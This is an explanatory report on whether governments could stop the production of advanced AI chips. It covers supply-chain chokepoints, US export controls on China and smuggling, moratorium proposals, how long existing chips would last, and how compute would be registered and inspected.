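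The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Its nearest competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, and China's SMIC is further behind. Even TSMC takes two to four years to build a new fab, sometimes longer, and a company without its experience would need much more time.

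AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between memory and processor very quickly. SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together have close to 80% of the market, and Samsung has about 20%, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The wider memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated price crashes drove most of them out. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM, but Chinese versions are about two generations behind.

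The next stage, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory on a thin base full of tiny wires. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, and Nvidia has reserved more than half of TSMC's expected capacity for 2026. TSMC has greatly expanded this capacity since 2023, which suggests that a competitor could catch up faster here than in fabrication. Many electronics companies in many countries can do the final stage, which is mounting the finished chips on boards and building them into servers and racks.

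| Stage | Capable firms | Main countries | Market share | Time a newcomer would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and a few others | United States, China | Nvidia is the largest | A few years |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | More than ten years |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung, Intel and SMIC are behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | TSMC about 90% | Two to four years to build a fab, and much longer to learn to run it |
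| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung; CXMT is starting | South Korea, United States, China | SK Hynix and Micron nearly 80%, Samsung about 20% | Probably five years or more |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with a few smaller rivals | Taiwan | TSMC has nearly all of it for AI chips | Probably a few years |
| Server assembly | Dozens | Taiwan, China, Mexico, United States | No single firm dominates | Months |

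### Which governments could stop the flow

Making an AI chip requires every stage of production, so a government that controls one stage can hold up the rest. Taiwan could stop most production by closing TSMC's fabs, and South Korea could do so by stopping its two memory companies. In either case, deliveries of new chips would shrink within months, as manufacturers used up their stocks of parts.

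Neither Taiwan nor South Korea could be sure of keeping production stopped by itself. If Taiwan closed TSMC's fabs at home, TSMC would still have its first fab in Arizona, and Nvidia could redesign its chips for Samsung or Intel. If South Korea stopped making memory, Micron would expand. But these substitutes would take years to replace the lost production, so either government alone could cause a long interruption.

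The Netherlands has a complete monopoly through ASML, but a Dutch ban would have less immediate effect because the machines ASML has already sold would keep printing chips. The ban would mainly prevent chip production from expanding, at least until those machines needed parts and repairs that only ASML could provide.

The United States has more ways to intervene than any other country. Most of the leading AI chip designers are American, and TSMC would have few AI chips to make if Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD stopped ordering them. American companies also supply much of the machinery and software that fabs use, and the US government has used this dependence to give itself legal power to intervene.

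Ordinary American export controls cover goods that leave the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad with American technology. The rule covers TSMC's chips because TSMC uses American machines to make them, so it may need an American licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to China, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American. A company that ignored the rule could lose access to American machines, software and customers.

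The rule is very broad. ICLE, a law and economics research group, quotes the export-control specialist Gregory Allen, who thinks a December 2024 update may have covered every chipmaking machine made anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government kept the worldwide scope of the version for AI chips when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026.

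But the rule applies to shipments between foreign countries. It doesn't forbid TSMC to make AI chips or send them to the United States, where most AI computing power ends up. To stop production for everyone, the US government would need some other power over American chip designers or imports. It could also bar American companies from supplying fabs that made AI chips, and the threat might be enough, because fabs constantly need parts and repairs.

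### What export controls on China have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of whether governments can cut off the supply of chips.

The controls have not stopped Chinese production. According to Allen, SMIC was selling chips made with a 7-nanometre process by July 2022, a few months before the controls began. It had no EUV machines, so it used an older type of lithography that needs several passes to print the finest patterns, which is slower and wastes more chips. Allen thinks the controls then limited SMIC to a few tens of thousands of wafers of these chips a month, when it had planned to make hundreds of thousands. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates 60,000 a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative.

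Huawei uses SMIC's fabs for its Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each much more powerful than an Ascend. In total computing power, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's equals 23 million.

Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the processors need high-bandwidth memory, and in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. The controls on memory have therefore delayed Huawei, though perhaps not by much.

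Huawei has also depended on foreign parts that the controls should have kept from it. When engineers took apart its leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese buyers have also obtained many of Nvidia's own chips. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of about 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

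China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggled AI chips could explain the difference. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found a much smaller flow in official Chinese records, where universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

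Other companies did not need to smuggle chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought restricted chips and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet. Companies had reason to think this was legal, although the US government now maintains that it never was. The November 2026 rule explicitly requires a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for sales to those four countries and Brazil.

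These routes have probably helped China train its best models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. The patterns cannot show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented ones abroad.

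### The changing rules for the H20 and H200

American policy on chip exports to China has changed several times. Nvidia responded to the early controls by designing weaker chips that it could still sell in China, including the H20. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, which in effect stopped sales, but that summer it agreed to let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is much more powerful.

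The formal rule followed in January 2026, limiting sales to China to half the volume shipped to American customers and requiring sellers to show that exports would not reduce American supply. IFP estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s, which would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

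Then the Chinese government held up the imports because it wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

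ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that, after four years of export controls, China has computing power equal to roughly 2.8 million H100s, or an eighth of the world's. The true figure could be as low as 1.8 million or as high as 4.8 million. Some chips got through the controls, and the government that imposed them kept changing its policy, but China would probably have much more computing power without them. When the H200 became available, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of them, which would have added about 70% to the 2.8 million.

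### Denying one country and stopping everyone

A complete stop would be harder to evade than the export controls are. Smugglers can get Nvidia's chips because Nvidia sells millions of them legally to other buyers, and Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia because somebody was allowed to ship them there. If nobody made new AI chips, smugglers could only move existing ones. The main remaining sources of new chips would be secret production and open production in countries that refused to join.

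A complete stop on AI chips would also be simpler to enforce than the export controls, because officials would only have to decide which chips are too powerful. Under the export controls, they also have to decide which customers are really Chinese and which data centres serve them.

But persuading governments and companies to accept a complete stop would be much harder. Denying chips to China costs Nvidia little while it has more orders than it can fill. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled, it moved some of its production capacity at TSMC to newer chips for American customers. A complete stop would leave it with no AI customers. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, expected it to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest families of chips through 2027.

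The US government would also need a different motive from the one behind its restrictions on China. It has restricted China's chip supply to protect the American lead in AI, and even then it later allowed sales of the H20 and H200 there. To stop production for everyone, it would have to give up the source of that lead.

### Proposals for a full stop

Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on chip production as one of several plans for halting dangerous AI. Inspectors would only need to check that certain factories had stopped, whereas other plans require them to find out what existing chips are computing, which is technically difficult and exposes companies' secrets. Advanced chips come from a few dozen large, expensive factories, which rival governments could watch by satellite or by tracking their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues think this monitoring would be easy even for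 countries that do not trust each other.

They also think the option of acting alone could make an agreement more likely. If a government believed its rival was able and willing to stop production by itself, it might prefer to negotiate the terms. The United States could plausibly make such a threat, but it would be weak against China, whose own fabs would keep working.

MIRI is more confident in its online supplement, claiming that it "would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips" because governments would need to monitor only a small number of key suppliers. This is reasonable as a description of the physical task, since inspectors could visit every advanced fab in the world in a few weeks, whereas they could not visit every network. But it leaves out most of the political difficulty. MIRI also warns readers not to treat the supplement's suggestions as confident or authoritative.

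A more drastic proposal is to dismantle the fabs and have governments buy back the AI chips people already own. Restarting production would then take years, so a later government could not quickly reverse the decision. Dismantling the fabs would also cost far more than closing them, because a closed fab can reopen if the danger passes.

The general idea is older than today's AI boom. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* discusses running a copy of a human brain on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. The essay argues that governments could delay this by regulating chip factories, or fabs, because there are so few of them. Twenty companies could make chips with the technology of about 2001, but only five could use that of about 2012. The price of a fab rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010, and by 2017 TSMC expected its next one to cost $20 billion.

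Gwern argues that regulation would slow computing even if it drove chipmaking into many small, hidden workshops. A fab makes chips cheaply only because it makes so many and its staff learn from making them. Small workshops would produce few chips at a very high price. The industry has become more concentrated since Gwern wrote this, which supports the argument. SMIC is a partial exception, but it is a large company backed by a powerful state. Gwern doesn't claim that slowing chipmaking would be a good idea, and points out that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

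### Telling AI chips from others

A fab that makes AI chips can also make chips for phones and laptops. IFP reports that TSMC's 4-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. If governments closed the fabs, monitoring would be easy, but the supply of chips for new phones would stop too. If they allowed the fabs to make other chips, somebody would have to check which chips they made. Barnett and colleagues rate a verified shutdown as technically ready now, but think that methods for inspecting working fabs still need significant development.

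The US government already has to make this distinction for its export controls. It presumes that an advanced processor is an AI chip unless the companies involved can show otherwise. One way to show this has been to have an approved packaging company certify that the processor has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit works well for phone chips, which typically have about 20 billion transistors compared with 80 billion in an H100, but it works badly for the chips in powerful personal computers. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, and large graphics cards for video games have similar numbers.

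High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better sign of an AI chip, because phones and ordinary computers don't use it. A ban on making HBM would stop nearly all the best AI chips and leave most consumer products alone. Chip designers could partly get around the ban by using other memory. Half of the Ascend chips that Huawei plans to ship in 2026 probably use memory similar to a phone's. This memory moves data more slowly than HBM, so Huawei intends these chips for the part of inference where memory speed matters least, when the model reads the user's question.

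Any fixed limit on performance would also encourage companies to design chips just below it, as Nvidia did for China. Regulators would have to keep revising the limit, or approve each design before a fab could make it. Approval seems practical because a fab knows which design it is printing. A few hundred unauthorised chips might get through, but a developer would need many thousands to train a large model, and a batch of a few hundred thousand probably wouldn't get through.

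### The cost of stopping

A shortage of even cheap chips can be costly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers could not finish vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS puts the industry's losses in 2021 at about $210 billion. Most car chips come from older production lines, which could keep running if only AI chip production stopped, but not if whole companies were closed.

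The worst case would be losing all of Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. That figure includes the war's other effects, so it is far above the likely cost of closing TSMC entirely, but it helps explain why governments would want to keep TSMC's other production going.

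A stop that covered only AI chips could help people who buy phones and computers. AI companies now outbid other customers for processors and memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expect shortages to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. If AI orders disappeared, factories could gradually switch back to making chips for phones and computers, and prices would fall.

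The losses would instead fall on the companies and countries that supply AI. AI chips take up about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2026, and SemiAnalysis, whose figures IFP cites, expects 86% in 2027. Apple and Qualcomm, which together provided about a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025, could not quickly fill that much capacity. Taiwan's government might also worry that other countries would be less willing to defend the island if they needed its factories less. South Korea would lose much of its memory boom, and American investors would lose a lot of money on data centres that could no longer get chips.

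Closing the 3-nanometre lines completely would harm phone makers less in 2027 than in 2026, because AI will already have taken most of the capacity. But as AI grows, the chip companies, their investors and their governments will have more to lose.

### If China kept producing

If every other country stopped, China could still make some AI chips from its own parts. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 990,000 could use memory made in China. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s, slightly more than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. But only about 240,000 of those Ascends would have the fast memory that large training runs need. IFP's estimate implies lower Chinese production, equal to about 250,000 H100s.

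This is a small fraction of current world production, but it would be nearly all of what remained. Chinese developers could use it themselves. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the Ascends with fast memory in a new data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, a total that includes some with smuggled memory. Other countries could not count on buying the rest. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company has no plans for large exports because Chinese demand already exceeds supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

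China would also find it harder to expand. Its fabs still use foreign machines, and it would lose the smuggled processors and memory that have supplemented its own production. But in the longer run, if the Chinese government expected the foreign stop to last, it would have a strong reason to spend heavily on replacements, and Chinese memory production is already growing quickly.

The Chinese government might still join a moratorium. It would be giving up a much smaller industry than the United States would, and stopping American production would keep the gap in computing power from growing. It also has reason to fear a badly designed stop that interrupted the supply of ordinary chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But China would have to let foreigners verify that SMIC and Huawei had stopped making AI chips, after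 the United States had spent years trying to hold both companies back. It might also suspect the United States, which has most of the world's existing AI chips, of trying to preserve its lead.

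## How long existing AI chips would keep working

If every factory stopped making AI chips, the chips already in data centres would probably keep working for years. In Meta's large training run for a 2024 model, faults affected about 9% of the chips a year. At that rate, about 64% would still work after five years, even if every fault were permanent. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, which could more than make up for the losses. A production stop alone would slow AI down without halting it. The delay might be a few years or several decades, depending mostly on how fast methods would improve when nobody could get more chips.

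### Stock and flow

A production stop would end the flow of new chips but would not affect existing ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that AI chips sold by January 2026 totaled more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled during 2025, which means about 10 million were added that year, and that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If 2026 followed that trend, factories added about 25 million more, and the stock is now about 40 million.

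That sum is rough, but it fits other figures. Nvidia alone is expected to make 23 million in 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected 100 million by the end of 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026.

Forty million H100 equivalents would fill about 90 sites the size of Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin. Some of these chips are not running yet. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, and three months of sales at the current rate come to about 8 million H100 equivalents. The computing power in use would therefore keep rising for a few months after production stopped.

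### What the failure rates measure

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3. Data Center Dynamics reports that the run used 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. As a yearly rate per chip, that is

220 ÷ (16,384 × 54/365) = 0.09, or 9%.

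Other ways of counting give different rates. Epoch AI counts 268 chip-related faults, or 11% a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year, but this seems to include every interruption, even those caused by software or network cables.

None of these figures shows how many chips died, because a chip that interrupts training may work again after a restart or a repair. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. It traces 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven machines. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, faults in the chips and their memory came to only about three a year for every 100 chips.

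The same paper gives a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is nearly three times as many failures per chip. If the mix of causes were the same, the 3% would go back up to about 9%.

Some older or less detailed sources give higher failure rates. Researchers who followed 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer over six years found that each chip averaged 2.9 years between failures, a failure rate of about 34% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failing at a rate of 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the supplier, which might have no replacements to send after production stopped.

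### Whether chips last three years or six

The public dispute about chip lifetimes is mostly about money. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that this was too long for equipment with a two- or three-year product cycle, and that it overstated the companies' profits. Nvidia replied that chips it had released in 2020 were still heavily used. Both could be right, because a chip can work perfectly and still not be worth keeping in a data center.

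According to Epoch AI, the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, does about 32% as much computing as an H100 and uses 400 watts. The B300, from 2025, does about 2.5 times as much as an H100 and uses 1,400 watts. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply could therefore get about 2.3 times as much computing by replacing its A100s with B300s, even if all the A100s still worked.

After a production stop, owners would have no newer chips to install, so they would keep each old chip for as long as its work was worth more than the electricity it used. Used chips, which normally lose about 30% of their price each year, would probably become more valuable. Operators would have reason to repair chips that they now scrap, take parts from dead ones, and run the rest a little slower to keep them cool. If the stop covered only AI chips, factories could still supply drives and cables. The physical failure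 rate is therefore a better guide than the lifetimes in company accounts to how long the stock would last.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking stock

If a constant share of the remaining chips fails each year, the stock after t years is

S × e^(−ht),

where S is the stock when production stops, h is the yearly failure rate and e is about 2.718. With h at 0.09, about 64% remains after five years, and half remains after 7.7 years. The table applies the formula to three failure rates, treating every fault as permanent. The last row uses Epoch AI's own assumption, that chips last five years on average and that most fail within a year and a half of that age.

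| Assumption | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year (Meta's newer job) | 91% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 76% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years |
| 34% a year (Titan) | 36% | 18% | 3% | 2 years |
| Lifespans around 5 years | 91% | 50% | Almost none | 5 years |

The first three rows assume that an eight-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. This simplifies the arithmetic but is probably wrong for electronics that run hot under heavy load. The last row allows for wear, but its five-year average is a midpoint between estimates of three and nine years, and both estimates count faults that may not have permanently disabled the chip. Nobody has run millions of modern AI chips for ten years, so the ten-year figures are close to guesses.

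Even so, such a large stock would take a long time to become small. If the stock shrank by 9% a year, 40 million H100 equivalents would take nearly 11 years to fall to 15 million, roughly the world's total at the start of 2026. If chips lasted around five years, the same decline would take five and a half years.

Wear could disrupt the largest training runs sooner. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional run on 100,000 chips takes 10 minutes to restart, so with a failure every 18 minutes, it spends only 44% of its time training. If ageing chips failed twice as often, the next failure would usually come before the run had restarted. Meta's new method restarts only the group of chips containing the broken one, which cuts the delay to three minutes and raises training time to 80%. At double the failure rate, a three-minute delay would still leave about two-thirds of the time for training.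 Developers could also use fewer chips for each run, so wear would make giant runs harder but not rule them out.

### Better methods on fewer chips

Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of performance. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions two of the methods responsible. FlashAttention rearranges a common calculation to suit the design of the chips, and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Published estimates of the overall improvement range from about 3 to about 6 times a year.

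If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the useful computing from the stock is

S × e^(−ht) × gᵗ.

If efficiency triples every year (g = 3) and chips fail at a rate of 0.09 per year (h = 0.09), the surviving chips can do about 21 times as much work after three years as the full stock could at the start. This is because 76% of the chips remain, and each does the work that 27 did originally. If efficiency grows sixfold every year (g = 6), the increase is about 165 times. Efficiency that triples every year doubles in less than eight months, while half the chips take 7.7 years to fail.

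This means that the remaining chips could do what 21 times as many can do today, not that AI models would become 21 times better. Some improvements help only with certain tasks or only in very large models, so a single yearly figure leaves out a lot of variation.

A more serious objection is that efficiency would improve more slowly if computing power stopped growing. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which compete with other uses for the same chips. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so they also need to run tests on large models. All the estimates also come from years when computing power was growing several-fold a year, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

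Some slowdown therefore seems likely, but it would have to be extreme to stop the growth in useful computing. At a failure rate of 9%, efficiency has to improve by only about 9.4% a year to offset the losses, so progress could slow to a tenth of its current speed and still be enough. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that progress in methods depends mainly on human skill and effort. If so, it could continue with existing chips, which is one reason the supplement also calls for limits on research.

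### The growth that a stop would prevent

A production stop would still make a big difference, because the stock of chips would otherwise keep growing. If it kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would be about 16 times as large after three years. If production stopped and 9% of chips failed each year, the stock would instead shrink to 76% of its current size, leaving developers with about a twentieth of the chips they would otherwise have.

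If efficiency tripled every year whether or not the supply of new chips stopped, useful computing would grow about 21-fold in three years with a stop and 420-fold without one. Without a stop, developers would reach the 21-fold increase in 18 months, so on these assumptions a stop would roughly halve the speed of progress.

Stopping the supply of chips might limit AI agents more than this comparison suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the past year the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips, and a stop would prevent improvements in this hardware as well as growth in the number of chips.

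### A few years or several decades

Estimates of how long a halt in chip production would delay dangerous AI vary widely. Barnett and colleagues say it might do so "by decades" even if governments neither controlled existing chips nor restricted research, though they think both measures would help. According to an informal estimate from an online discussion, ending all processor production worldwide would make such AI take 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive, adding no more than a few years.

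The same model can produce either answer. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI needs 10 or 1,000 times as much useful computing as the world has now. The table shows how long developers would take to reach each level if 9% of chips failed each year after a stop.

| | 10 times today's useful computing | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stop, efficiency triples every year | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
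| Stop, efficiency still triples every year | 2.3 years | 6.8 years |
| Stop, efficiency improves half as fast (1.7 times a year) | 5 years | 15 years |
| Stop, efficiency improves a quarter as fast (1.3 times a year) | 12 years | 37 years |

The waiting time doubles in the second row, which is within the range of the informal estimate. In the last row, where dangerous AI needs 1,000 times as much computing, the delay is more than three decades. That figure is probably too low, because most of the chips could have worn out before then, and developers might never reach the target.

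The disagreement therefore comes down to two assumptions. The first is how much computing dangerous AI needs. Barnett and colleagues think the necessary hardware may not exist yet, whereas the informal estimate assumes that existing chips are enough to produce AI that is uneven but far better than people at most things. If they are enough, stopping the supply of chips would prevent future growth in computing, but developers would lack only the right methods. The second assumption is how much progress would slow with a fixed stock of chips, and there is almost no direct evidence on that.

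The date of the stop also matters, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. If production stopped a year from now rather than today, developers would keep about 100 million H100 equivalents instead of 40 million. "Decades" seems possible if the stop came early and also slowed research, but optimistic if companies kept today's chips and were free to improve their methods.

### Finding the existing chips

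To stop existing chips from being used to run or train AI, governments would have to control those chips as well. They could order operators to switch off machines, but would first need to know where the machines were. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of the technology for several ways of doing this. "High" means there are no technological obstacles, "medium" means much more work is needed, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

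| Measure | How it would work | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips | Manufacturers and distributors report where they sent past and future chips | High |
| Periodic inspections | Inspectors visit data centres and count the chips | High |
| Continuous monitoring | Inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras stay on site | High |
| Declared sites | Owners move their chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
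| Location tracking in the chip | The chip itself proves where it is | Low |
| Built-in controls on use | The chip reports or limits what it computes | Low |

A register would be much easier to start because five American companies own most AI computing power. Outsiders can already find many of the data centers without legal powers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The rest would be harder to find, especially smuggled or resold chips. Epoch AI says it has more trouble tracking clusters that go offline than new ones, and that it probably counts some second-hand chips twice. Government inspectors could check serial numbers, but they would have a similar problem if owners could sell chips without reporting it.

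Moving chips into declared sites would make inspections easier, but it would require a large construction project. Suitable buildings need enormous amounts of electricity, and the move would interrupt the work of everyone using the chips, including hospitals and universities. It would also concentrate a great deal of computing power where a thief, or a government that abandoned the agreement, could seize it.

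Inspectors would find a large secret site more easily than a small one. In discussing chips hidden inside a mountain, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, an American military complex in Colorado, could power about 10,000 advanced AI chips. Running them continuously would take about one tanker of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take 20 tankers. Satellites could detect the trucks, or the power lines if the site used the grid.

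Better training methods would gradually weaken this kind of monitoring. The supplement assumes that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same training would take about 3,700 chips after three years, and a tanker every two or three days could keep them running. After five years it would take about 400 chips, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Governments that relied on finding huge buildings would have to keep lowering the size threshold for inspections.

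### Finding out what a chip is doing

Counting chips doesn't show how owners use them. A government might want to let a hospital keep running an existing model but stop anyone from training a better one. Barnett and colleagues give a high rating to controls that cover a whole data centre, such as remote off switches, limits on the links between chips, and external measurements that help distinguish training from inference. They give a low rating to software that checks what a chip is computing, because the chip's owner could interfere with it.

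Controls inside the chip would in principle be more precise, but they don't combine well with a production stop. The supplement says governments could verify a chip's use remotely if manufacturers designed new chips for the purpose. Most existing chips lack such features, and a complete stop would prevent anyone from replacing them. Governments would have to inspect the old chips in person or allow some production of new, controlled ones. Allowing some production would remove the simple rule that makes a stop easy to check.

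Turning existing chips off would be simpler, because no one would need to find out what they are computing. Barnett and colleagues include this in another of their plans, meant for a world that acts only after an emergency. Some verified uses could continue, but the most reliable version would also end most of the useful services people get from AI.

### Privacy and freedom to do research

A register of large data centres would affect few people directly, since most people own no AI chips and an H100 costs about $30,000. But inspectors could learn companies' secrets, and a government that knew who rented computing power could target critics or competitors. Iran's identity checks on people who rent servers show that this kind of targeting is a real danger. Using independent inspectors and limiting access to the register would help, though neither would do much good under a government that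 ignored its own laws.

The limits on research would be much more intrusive. To slow improvements in methods, Barnett and colleagues consider banning some kinds of research, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking where key researchers are and who employs them. The supplement also suggests requiring an export licence to publish certain work. In the 1990s the US government tried to require one for publishing encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged this as a restriction on free speech and won rulings in federal court. The government later relaxed its rules. A licence requirement for AI research would probably face a similar challenge.

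Supporters reply that the group affected is small. The supplement estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people can do this research now, though it says conservative estimates are much higher. It also proposes gentler measures. Scientists could adopt a voluntary ban, as biologists did for some genetic experiments after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, or governments could pay researchers to work on something else, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists. These measures would restrict freedom less, but the supplement says voluntary restraint would probably not be enough while AI companies pay so well.

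Barnett and colleagues accept that all this would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development and delay some of its benefits. They argue that acting early would require less intrusion. If dangerous AI needs 100,000 chips, governments can inspect only large data centres, but they would have to inspect far more places if it eventually needs only a few hundred chips or runs on home computers. The argument is persuasive if such AI is coming anyway, but people who doubt the danger would have to accept real restrictions now to avoid worse ones that may never be necessary.
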